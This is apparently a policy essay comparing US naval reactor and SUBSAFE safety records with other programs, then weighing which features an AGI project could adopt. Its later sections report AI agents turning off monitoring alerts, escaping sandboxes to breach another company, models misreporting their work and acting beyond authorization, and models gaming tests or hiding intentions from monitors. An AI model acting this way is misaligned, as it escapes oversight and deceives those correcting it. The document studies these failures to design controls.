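Suppose that each reactor has the same small chance of an accident every year, *r*, and that accidents happen independently. The chance of having none in *N* reactor-years is then about e<sup>−rN</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, set this chance at 5 percent:

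e<sup>−rN</sup> = 0.05, so rN ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/N

When no accidents have been observed, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the accident rate at 95% confidence. For 5,400 reactor-years, the limit is one accident in 1,800 reactor-years. For 7,700, it is one in about 2,570.

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program had 97 reactors at the end of 2024. At the upper limit on the accident rate, a fleet of that size would have an accident about every 26 years. The real rate may be far lower, but 7,700 reactor-years without an accident are not enough to prove it.

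American power companies have run their reactors for about 5,000 reactor-years and have had one meltdown at a large water-cooled station, Three Mile Island. If civil and naval reactors had the same accident rate, a single accident among them would have about a 39 percent chance of being civil, because civil reactors account for 5,000 of the 12,700 combined reactor-years. So the accident counts alone can't establish that NR is safer than the civil industry.

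A naval reactor is also much smaller than one at a power station and seldom runs at full power, so it has less decay heat to remove after an emergency shutdown. But it has to work in a moving warship, close to its crew. The formula also treats 1958 and 2024 as equally risky, although the designs and procedures have changed a great deal.

NR's record is still impressive, but the case for its safety should rest more on what people can measure every year, such as radiation doses, equipment faults and examination results, than on the absence of a very rare event.

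### Submarine losses before and after SUBSAFE

SUBSAFE's record looks even more dramatic. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, USS Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

The count begins with the early days of submarines. F-4, the first on the list, sank off Honolulu in 1915. Boats of that period had weaker hulls, poor means of escape and batteries that could give off explosive gas, and they spent much of their time on the surface, where ships ran into them. A comparison that starts after the Second World War is fairer:

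| | September 1945 to April 1963 | After April 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | About 18 years | About 63 years |
| Average number of submarines in service | Roughly 100 | Roughly 100 |
| Losses at sea | 3 | 1 |
| Submarines lost | Cochino, Stickleback, Thresher | Scorpion |

Submarines almost certainly became safer. If the risk had never changed, the chance of at least three of the four losses falling in the first period would have been only about 3 or 4 percent. Fleet size doesn't explain the difference, because although the fleet was larger than average in the 1960s and 1980s and is smaller now, its average size was similar in the two periods.

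SUBSAFE does not explain all of that improvement. USS Cochino sank off Norway in 1949 after battery explosions and a fire, and USS Stickleback sank near Hawaii in 1958 after a collision with a destroyer escort. Better pipe joints would not have prevented either loss. Nuclear submarines depend less on their batteries and spend less time on the surface than diesel submarines do, so both kinds of accident would probably have become rarer anyway.

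That leaves Thresher as the only loss in the first period that SUBSAFE might have prevented. Even if the risk of such an accident had stayed the same throughout, there would have been about a 22 percent chance of the one accident falling in the first period. The physical evidence for SUBSAFE is stronger than the statistics. Thresher probably went to sea with hundreds of bad joints and an air system that froze, and the Navy then replaced such joints and systems throughout the fleet.

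Scorpion sank on May 22, 1968, about 400 miles southwest of the Azores, with 99 men aboard. After Thresher, the Navy limited each submarine's depth and maneuvers until it was recertified, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Scorpion still had a depth limit when it sank, five years after Thresher, because the Navy had put off some of its safety work to get it back to sea sooner.

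The court of inquiry could not establish why Scorpion sank. Some investigators suspected one of its own torpedoes, and others a battery explosion. If either is right, certification might not have saved the boat, and its loss is weak evidence about SUBSAFE. If Scorpion flooded through a faulty fitting, the loss shows what could happen to a boat that had not been through the program. No certified submarine has been lost, but that record leaves out Scorpion, which the Navy chose to operate without a certificate.

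The count also leaves out USS Miami. A shipyard worker set fire to it in 2012, and the Navy scrapped it because repairs would have cost too much. Nobody died, and SUBSAFE doesn't cover fire.

### Other navies and the Army

If single ownership explains NR's record, other programs with one owner should also do well, and programs that divide responsibility should do worse. The table compares several of them. All the reactor-year figures except NR's are rough estimates.

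| Program | Who was responsible | Experience | Serious accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | One office, from design to disposal | 7,700 reactor-years | None |
| Soviet and Russian navies | One state, with the work split between the navy and several ministries | 6,000 reactor-years | At least five reactor accidents |
| US Army | One joint office with the Atomic Energy Commission | Under 100 reactor-years | SL-1 |
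| British navy | The defence ministry, private builders and separate regulators | 700 to 900 reactor-years | No known reactor accident |
| French navy | The navy, the atomic energy commission and industrial companies | 500 reactor-years | No known reactor accident |
| US power companies | Many owners under one national regulator | 5,000 reactor-years | Three Mile Island |
| Space shuttle | NASA, with contractors | 135 flights | Challenger and Columbia |

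Only the Soviet record differs from Naval Reactors' by more than chance can explain. At the Soviet rate of one accident per 1,200 reactor-years, Naval Reactors would have had about six accidents by now, and the probability of its having none would be about 1 in 600.

In July 1961 a pipe in the reactor cooling system of the Soviet submarine K-19 failed at sea. The boat had no backup system for cooling the core. Sailors went into the reactor compartment to build one, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. In August 1985, at Chazhma Bay near Vladivostok, workers who had just refueled another submarine lifted the reactor lid too far and pulled the control rods out with it. The reactor exploded and killed ten people.

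A monopoly within one country did not remove competitive pressure from the Soviet nuclear submarine program. A Soviet builder had no domestic competitor that could overtake it, but the program was racing the US Navy and rushed K-19 into service before the submarine was ready.

Still, the Soviet Union is an imperfect test of the single-owner argument. The state owned everything, but no office had NR's combination of powers. One ministry built the submarines, another was responsible for the reactors, and the navy had to accept and operate what they delivered. A supporter of NR could reasonably say that the Soviet Navy lacked someone like Rickover with the authority to refuse a bad submarine.

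The Army's nuclear power program, which began in 1954, is a closer match to NR because it was also a joint office of a military service and the Atomic Energy Commission. It built small reactors for remote bases. One of the first, SL-1, exploded in 1961 after a crewman raised the central control rod by hand during maintenance. Nobody knows why he pulled it so far. NR later used the accident in its training.

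The design allowed that one rod to start the reactor by itself. Control rods had also been sticking for months, but crews kept running the reactor. NR and the Army program operated within the same government at the same time and had the same partner agency, so their formal structure explains little of the difference in their safety records. The Army program was younger and much smaller, and it did not have a single technically expert chief who stayed for decades.

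Britain and France divide the work more than the United States does. In Britain, Rolls-Royce makes the reactors, other companies build and maintain the submarines, and separate military and civilian regulators oversee different parts of the work. Neither country has had a known reactor accident, but they have too little operating experience for this to be strong evidence. At the Soviet accident rate, the two navies together would have expected only about one accident, and would have had about a one-in-three chance of none.

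The British record also isn't independent of NR's. Britain's first nuclear submarine, HMS Dreadnought, had an American reactor, and the two countries have shared naval reactor technology since 1958. Some of Britain's success may therefore be due to NR.

Britain has had reactor faults that did not lead to accidents. In 2000 HMS Tireless leaked cooling water from a crack near a weld, and the navy recalled its other attack submarines for inspection. At Britain's prototype reactor in Scotland, operators found rising radioactivity in the cooling water in 2011 and traced it to microscopic cracks in the fuel cladding. They got this warning because the prototype ran each type of core at least two years before submarines did, according to The Ecologist's *The nuclear-powered submarine crisis*, an article critical of the program. The government decided in 2015 to close the site and rely on computer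 models.

The worst accident in the French nuclear fleet happened in 1994, when a burst of steam in a machinery compartment killed ten men aboard the submarine Émeraude, including the captain. The reactor was not damaged, so a safety record that counts only reactor accidents leaves out those deaths.

### A single owner that lost two shuttles

NASA was responsible for the space shuttle from design to retirement and had no American rival in human spaceflight. It lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people aboard. By then the shuttle had flown 113 times, so it had failed about once in 57 flights. Spaceflight is much more dangerous than running a reactor, so the rates are not comparable, but NASA's investigators thought both accidents could have been avoided.

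About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem, although the original requirements did not allow them. A group of engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but the managers did not think the pictures were needed. Hot gas entered the wing during reentry and destroyed the shuttle.

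The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with NR, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, an independent nonprofit that checks whether Air Force rockets are ready to launch. It found several differences:

- NR managers looked for minority opinions, while dissent had trouble rising through NASA's hierarchy.
- SUBSAFE rarely waived its requirements, and NASA waived its own more easily.
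- The Navy taught staff about Thresher and Scorpion, but NASA did not use its past accidents to train new engineers and managers.
- SUBSAFE was fairly well protected from budget pressure, while a shuttle manager had to balance safety against cost and schedule.

The board concluded that an independent technical authority should control requirements and waivers and have as much say as the program managers. It said both Navy programs separate technical and funding authority from program management. This describes SUBSAFE well but is an odd description of NR, whose director is responsible for both the budget and the standards. NASA's own comparison, published the same summer, had found that NR's structure resembled the shuttle program's. The board was probably right about the behavior it wanted NASA to copy, but NR was a poor example of the structure it recommended.

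The Aerospace Corporation is a better example. It owns no rockets, but it got credit for safety as an outside reviewer. The board reported that launches Aerospace verified failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The rockets and customers were different, so independent checking can't explain the whole gap.

NASA had also received many warnings about its safety offices. After Challenger, a presidential commission wanted an independent office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but left most safety staff dependent on money from the programs they were supposed to check, which GAO criticized in 1990. In 1999 another team found that the shuttle program was using past success to justify more risk. In 2002, the year before Columbia was lost, a task force proposed giving an independent safety organization one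 of three "keys" needed to approve a launch, an arrangement much like SUBSAFE's.

NASA had authority over the shuttle and could have carried out any of these recommendations. But the shuttle had no competitor or outside regulator, so nobody could easily force NASA to do so.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The board drew on two theories of why organizations have accidents. High reliability theory holds that a well-run organization can operate dangerous technology for long periods without disaster. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley developed it in the 1980s by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They found that people there kept looking for problems, checked one another's work and let whoever knew most make urgent decisions, regardless of rank.

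Normal accident theory is more pessimistic. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after studying Three Mile Island. He argued that a system with both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling* will eventually have an accident that no one could have foreseen, however careful its operators are. Interactive complexity means that failures combine in unexpected ways, and tight coupling means that each failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene. The Navy's account of Thresher fits the theory well, since a leak, an electrical fault, a reactor shutdown and frozen air pipes combined within minutes.

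Perrow and the high reliability theorists disagree most sharply about control. Perrow argued that complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central rules, and that no organization can do both well. High reliability theorists reply that the best organizations do both, switching as conditions change. NR tries to do both by requiring operators to follow procedures exactly but to stop when a procedure doesn't fit.

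Perrow's theory also implies that safety devices can add risk. A backup system adds parts that can fail or interact, and people may take more risks because they trust it. The Columbia board accepted this point but still wanted NASA to believe that accidents were preventable, because managers who think accidents are inevitable may accept risks they could have removed.

NR's record can't settle the argument between Perrow's normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Perrow calls accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. If his theory implied an average of one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, NR would still have about a one-in-five chance of having none in 7,700. High reliability theory also drew on the Berkeley group's study of a nuclear-powered carrier, so the Navy isn't a fully independent test of it.

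The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons, another hazard under central government control. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described a series of near misses that military discipline had not prevented, and found that loyalty and secrecy discouraged people from reporting errors. His findings weigh against the idea that one military owner will necessarily learn from its mistakes. No accident caused a nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosives in some bombs went off and scattered plutonium when the bombers carrying them crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968.

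### What became of NASA's technical authority

NASA promised to carry out the board's recommendations, but some in Congress doubted it would. At the House Committee on Science's hearing, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), the chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, worried that NASA was advertising changes to its safety organization that did not address the problems the board had found. He also suspected it was rushing to meet unrealistic launch dates.

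In late 2004 NASA adopted a system that was, on paper, close to SUBSAFE. The agency made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, and he gave formal warrants to engineers who would each control the standards for one subject or system. A program manager who wanted to depart from a standard would need the warrant holder's agreement.

The warrant system lasted about two years. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, thought it cut across the normal chain of command. He moved the authority to the engineering organizations at NASA's centers, which had their own line of reporting and funding outside the programs. An engineer who disagreed with a program manager could appeal up that line, ultimately to the administrator.

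The new arrangement had a public test in June 2006. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because they worried that foam could still break off certain parts of the fuel tank. Griffin heard their objections and decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could wait at the space station for rescue if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew on July 4 and returned safely.

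This was a great improvement on 2003. Senior people dissented in writing, and the person who overruled them gave his reasons openly. But under SUBSAFE's rules, Discovery would have stayed on the ground until the objectors were satisfied. NASA set out to build an independent authority that could stop a program, and ended up with something more like NR, where objections reach the top and one person decides.

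The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without another loss, but that proves little about the reforms. At the old rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 successful flights in a row was about two-thirds. NASA also redesigned the tank, inspected the heat shield in orbit and kept a rescue plan ready, and those changes may have mattered more than the changes in who reported to whom.

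### Competing utilities copy the Navy

American power companies tried a different way to learn from the Navy. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which owns no reactors and can't order anyone to shut one down. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of Nautilus, and it hired many other people from the nuclear Navy.

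Roughly every two years, INPO sends each power station a team that includes experienced staff from other companies, much like SUBSAFE's auditors. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and gives the station a grade. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but at a private annual meeting the chief executives learn how their stations compare with everyone else's. A bad grade is embarrassing and can raise a company's insurance costs.

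In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how peer pressure worked at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board of directors, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure helped change the management, but only after a regulator had used its legal power to close the plant.

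The industry's performance improved in INPO's first two decades. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic scrams in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000. These figures measure reliability more directly than safety, but the two are related because each unplanned scram tests equipment and operators under stress.

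Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. Several other things changed at the same time. The Commission tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and stationed inspectors at every plant. Companies gained experience, closed some of their worst reactors and learned to refuel faster.

Ownership also changed from the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition and a few large companies bought reactors from smaller ones. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and consolidation raised reactors' operating performance by about 10 percent. This offers some support for concentrating ownership in experienced companies. But those companies still competed, and each extra day of operation raised their profits, which gave them a reason to prevent breakdowns.

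INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only about a centimetre of stainless steel lining was holding back the high-pressure water. The damage had developed over years while INPO, the owner and the Commission all inspected the station.

Despite these failures, the civil industry has not had another meltdown since INPO began. It is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves, but the industry clearly improved without coming under a single owner.

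### What is left for ownership to explain

In 1979, Rickover warned people who hoped to improve civil reactors after Three Mile Island against picking out one element of his program. The accident illustrates his point, because the operators on duty had trained in the nuclear Navy, and that training was one of the elements outsiders most admired.

The operators had learned never to let a tank called the pressurizer fill completely with water, because the cushion of steam in it keeps the pressure steady. A valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing water, but the instruments showed the pressurizer filling, so they cut back the emergency cooling. This response would have been much less dangerous on a small naval reactor with little decay heat, but at a large power station it helped to uncover the core.

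His warning applies to ownership as well as training. For most of its history, NR has combined a single owner with long careers, a large technical staff, cautious designs, steady funding and constant examinations, so its record can't show how much each one contributes. Comparisons with other programs help a little. The Army program and NASA show that one responsible organization isn't enough. The British and French navies and the American utilities suggest that it may not be necessary, but the two navies have too little experience to prove it, and the utilities organized only after the Three Mile Island accident.

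Single ownership probably helps with some things. NR changed its emergency reactor procedures within weeks of losing Thresher, while INPO spent years trying to persuade the managers of Peach Bottom. An owner can order a correction, pay for it and keep the people who understand it, but an owner can also ignore advice for years, as NASA did.

The power to stop work and enough knowledge to tell when to stop it seem to matter more than ownership. NR has both in one office. SUBSAFE spreads them among three offices, and the civil industry divides them between INPO and a regulator. NASA always had the power to ground the shuttle, but in the 1990s it cut its safety staff, dropped more than half of its mandatory inspections and came to depend on contractors for much of the engineering knowledge it needed to judge the risk.

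## Which features an AGI project could adopt

Five features of NR and SUBSAFE could help an AGI project: technical authority, certification on evidence, training and selection, fault reporting, and written dissent. Each relies on conditions that AI developers often lack, though the Navy can usually count on them. For example, on its first day a project could give someone the power to stop work, but teaching that person when to use it would take longer, because engineers understand steel and reactors much better than anyone understands a frontier AI model.

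The seven safety features that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a government AGI project are:

- duties to report dangerous capabilities, with a protected channel for dissent
- rules for pausing work, including a safety case before it restarts
- a board whose decisions bind the project
- an audit team, and a separate team that estimates the risk
- a division that follows rival countries' progress and plans for crises
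- a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements
- limits on using AI to speed up AI research

Most of her models come from outside the Navy. They include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the cord that any worker can pull to stop a Toyota assembly line. None of the seven is about training the project's staff, which was one of Rickover's main concerns.

### Technical authority

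An engineer with technical authority over a hull valve has a drawing to enforce, and AI developers have a few rules that are nearly as definite. One applies to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. If graders also read it and mark down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of the text and act on them anyway. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders never see the reasoning.

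OpenAI accidentally broke this rule by giving graders access to the reasoning in some of the training for its recent models, and Anthropic had made the same mistake, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI argued that the training had not made its models harder to monitor, and the reviewer at Redwood, a separate safety research organization, mostly agreed. The Navy would call the mistake a non-conformance, and under SUBSAFE only the technical authority could have waived it.

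OpenAI divides this authority differently. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, company leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

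This arrangement resembles NR more than SUBSAFE, since objections go up to people who can overrule them. But the law requires NR's director to have a technical background and protects him with an eight-year term. A company's leaders have no such requirement or protection, and they have customers waiting for the next model.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give a board legal power to approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new scale and the use of a new model inside the project. Reversible decisions would need a simple majority, and more dangerous ones a supermajority. She contrasts this board with the weaker Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's weapons sites but can only make recommendations. Her board would rule on technical safety and leave strategy to others, though she concedes that the two are hard to separate. For example,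 fear of a foreign rival could affect how much risk the members accept.

Some evidence suggests that safety tests can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes did work the user had not authorized. According to the Wall Street Journal account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base.

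That was a real refusal, but it doesn't show that the safety staff could have stopped the launch against the leaders' wishes. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, and a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product.

An AGI project could give a safety office a SUBSAFE-style veto over work that breaks definite rules, such as rules on what graders may see or whether a training run may have internet access. But whether a model is safe enough can't be checked against a specification, the way a submarine part can be checked against a drawing, so one identifiable person or board would have to take responsibility for that judgment.

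### Certifying a hull and certifying a model

A safety case is the closest thing AI has to a SUBSAFE certificate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting, and recommends safety cases to AI companies and their regulators. Aviation and nuclear power already use them.

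Two years later, OpenAI endorsed the idea for training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover RL training but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

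| | Submarine hull | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Drawings, materials and a test depth | A description of wanted behavior that can't cover every situation |
| How it fails | Engineers know how steel cracks, corrodes and collapses | Nobody can reliably predict when a model will ignore its instructions |
| Inspection | X-rays and ultrasound show flaws in the metal | Researchers can read some internal activity, but not a model's aims |
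| Response to a test | The same as in service | Possibly better than in service |
| Source of the danger | Water pressure, which rises predictably with depth | Can include the model itself, which can look for a weak point |
| Life of the evidence | Years, with inspections | Until further training changes the model |

Even the people who build the models have trouble inspecting them. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution, partly because the company's researchers do not fully understand the systems they are making. A metallurgist can cut up a sample of steel and measure its toughness, but no one knows how to read a model's aims, if it has any stable ones, from the billions of numbers that training has adjusted.

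Developers therefore rely heavily on watching what a model does, which works less well if the model can recognize a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 10,000 trials. If it can't tell a trial from real work, its rate of misbehavior is probably below 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. If it recognizes 99 percent of the trials and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 provide any information, and the limit rises to 3 in 100. If it recognizes every trial, the trials provide no information about how it behaves in real use.

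According to The Indian Express, OpenAI suggests that developers track how often models recognize that they are being tested and stop a run if the rate passes a set threshold. The rule is sensible, but a model could recognize a test without giving any sign of it.

The pace of change in AI makes these features harder to adopt. By 2003 NR had built 27 plant designs in 55 years, or about one every two years. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in 2026 that the leading AI model changed about every seven weeks. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the lead in AI passes between companies while NR's designs all came from one office. But the final steps in certifying a new submarine usually take about three months, and an AI model held back that long might no longer be the leader.

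Even the first step of a safety case, deciding what system it covers, is difficult for AI. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers draw a boundary around the parts they are responsible for and then specify the system's operating conditions. If the boundary is too narrow, they miss some risks, as the Navy did with USS Dolphin's drainage features. If it is too wide, they are responsible for things they can't control.

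An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. An agent that can write programs and send messages can enlarge the system after engineers have defined its boundary. Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance group, thinks such difficulties stem from unsolved scientific questions about what agents and their goals are. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three other York researchers (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), also ties a safety case to a given context. This is harder to do for a general-purpose model, which may have millions of contexts, than for a torpedo hatch, which has one.

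*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a safety case about misalignment, meaning that a model does things its developers did not intend. The team listed nine ways harm could arise and wrote a couple of pages on each to explain why the evidence pointed to a low risk. It defended a few dozen small claims instead of three large ones.

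An AGI project's safety case is harder to review than a SUBSAFE weld record. If a conclusion depended on 30 independent claims, each 98 percent likely to be true, the chance that all 30 were true would be only about 55 percent. A well-constructed case can still be sound if a few of its claims are false, but someone has to work out which claims are essential.

### Certify the barriers first

SUBSAFE certifies a submarine's protection against flooding, not its safety in general. An AGI project could similarly narrow its task by certifying for each training run only that the model cannot escape and that people can stop it if it does.

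Those requirements are much easier to write down. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can reach), and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central stop system that OpenAI announced in November 2026. Every research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks that number before producing any output. Once somebody cancels a job, its models can produce output for at most 35 more seconds. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses all requests.

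A job that uses AI agents must be linked to an approved safety case before it can run. This resembles SUBSAFE's re-entry control, under which nobody may start work inside the boundary without authorization.

A requirement like "no output after 35 seconds" can produce objective quality evidence. Testers could cancel 1,000 jobs at random times and record how long each took to stop. OpenAI may well have done this, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has published no independent test results. OpenAI also hasn't said how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

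Certifying a barrier against an AI agent is still harder than certifying a hull, because an agent can search for a weak point and concentrate on it, while the sea at a given depth presses equally on every joint. A successful test shows that the tested models found no way out, but a more capable model might find one. The certificate should therefore expire whenever the project trains a more capable model, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

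### Training and selection

Reactor physics changes little during an operator's career, students practice on a plant much like the one they will run, and their examiners know the right answers. These conditions let Naval Reactors decide what a competent operator must know and test for that knowledge.

Competence is harder to define in AI. During the 24 weeks a sailor spends at Nuclear Power School, the leading model would change three or four times at the rate Epoch AI found. Skills such as isolating a network or investigating an incident would last, but much of what a student learned about a particular model would soon be out of date.

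Hastings-Woodhouse runs into this problem when she considers who should sit on her board. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk, so a long list of publications doesn't show that somebody can judge a safety case. Familiarity with those concepts also strongly predicted how people perceived the risk, so testing candidates on them would select partly for opinion. She would look for candidates in independent safety research groups and among people who test defense technology.

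Developers can safely replay an AI accident, which gives AI an advantage over reactors as a subject for training. OpenAI tested its improved monitoring system on the recorded activity from its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

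The engineers had studied that incident before they improved the system, which made the replay a somewhat easy test. An unplanned event in September was a fairer one. A model in training found a gap in the network restrictions, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends regular drills for such emergencies. Her example is CRITIC, which carries urgent intelligence warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The State Department now practices delivering messages in under ten minutes. An AGI project could start similar drills immediately.

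The rest of NR's training would be much harder to copy. No frontier developer appears to publish a qualification standard for the people who launch training runs or answer alerts, so outsiders can't tell how well prepared those people are. Models also do a growing share of the monitoring. A project can't interview a model the way Rickover interviewed officers, but it can run the same model through thousands of simulated emergencies in an afternoon, which no sailor could do.

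### Fault reporting

NR's event reports depend on faults that people can see, causes they can find and corrections they can check. Developers of AI agents can see plenty of faults in their systems, and they have better records than the Navy in one respect, because a computer can store every command an agent gives, along with any reasoning it writes down.

OpenAI has proposed keeping these transcripts in write-once storage, where nobody can alter them. Elaine Thomas could falsify steel tests for 32 years because she controlled the records. Such fraud becomes much harder if agents and researchers can't edit the transcripts, although a model's written reasoning may still be an incomplete account of why it acted.

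The published practice closest to NR's is the voluntary program described in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which appeared on September 16, 2026, with six reports on unexpected or worrying model behavior from the previous six months. Those six can't be compared with the thousands of reports filed internally at NR's prototypes, because OpenAI presumably has many more that it hasn't published.

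Some of OpenAI's disclosures follow NR's principle of reporting a fault before it hurts anyone. In October it revealed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened or turned off monitoring alerts, though no outside party was affected. NR would not close a report until it knew the cause, but OpenAI said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation," according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

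The July 2026 post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how OpenAI responded to failures that its earlier tests had missed, which appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This resembles the way NR handles a small fault, except that nobody outside the company checked whether the correction worked.

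People couldn't read every report that an AGI project's agents might generate. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one platform. If each generated reports at the rate of an NR prototype, 49 a year, they would produce nearly 1.5 million a year, or about 5,900 every working day. NR's 300 headquarters engineers would each have to read about 20 a day. An agent isn't a reactor, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

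OpenAI sorts alerts automatically. Probes first check for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person needs to see it. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

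Even a very good monitor could produce too many false alarms. If agents completed a million tasks a day and ten involved a serious breach, a monitor that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless tasks would raise about 1,009 alerts a day. Fewer than 1 in 100 would be real. The people on duty might learn to ignore them, like the alarms at Three Mile Island. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more breaches.

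Hastings-Woodhouse would also have technical teams report even when nothing has gone wrong. They would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability listed in advance, and each time the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set multiple. When she wrote in 2025, that multiple was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. She wants a project to report a capability well before it becomes dangerous enough to stop work. NR teaches captains to worry about picocuries for a similar reason.

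### Written dissent

A written objection needs a definite proposal, colleagues who can understand it, and enough time to consider it. AI researchers start small experiments too often and too informally for anyone to circulate a letter about each one. But starting a large training run or giving a model access to a new system is a definite decision. Hastings-Woodhouse lists checkpoints at which her board would have to approve further work, and written dissents would fit well there.

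Her model for handling dissent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions. A panel of three people, ideally technical experts from outside the objector's chain of command, considers the objection, and the objector can appeal. She would also let a representative argue the case so that the objector could stay anonymous, a protection NR does not offer.

Anonymity might not be enough, and the legal protection is uncertain. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that nobody has tested whether the law on government whistleblowers covers official dissent channels. Contractors have protection if they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but an AI researcher may find it hard to prove that a model poses such a danger when it hasn't yet done anything wrong. She suggests considering a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up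 would make a catastrophe less likely.

AI companies already have some informal forms of dissent. For example, researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's grading mistake. The review's author invited other AI companies to send similar documents for review. But neither OpenAI nor NR has published how many objections its staff make or how often they succeed.

Dissent can be useful without a complete theory of how AI works. It may even be more useful then, because the majority is more likely to be wrong, but disagreements are also harder to settle. If a metallurgist thinks a valve will crack, the laboratory can test one, whereas two researchers who disagree about whether a model is hiding something may both still be unsure after months of experiments.

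### When an agent leaves its test

A single case shows how the five features would work together. Suppose a project is testing an AI agent's computer skills, and the agent gets out of its sandbox and enters another organization's systems without permission. A project with rules based on the Navy's and Hastings-Woodhouse's might respond like this:

1. A monitor flags the activity and alerts the person on call. Anyone else who notices can also report it, including people at the other organization. The project preserves all the agent's records.
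2. The person on call stops the test without asking a manager. Any technical employee can demand the same thing through a designated colleague, who has no contact with the model in case it has become persuasive enough to change his mind. Whoever ordered the stop has an hour to justify it in writing.
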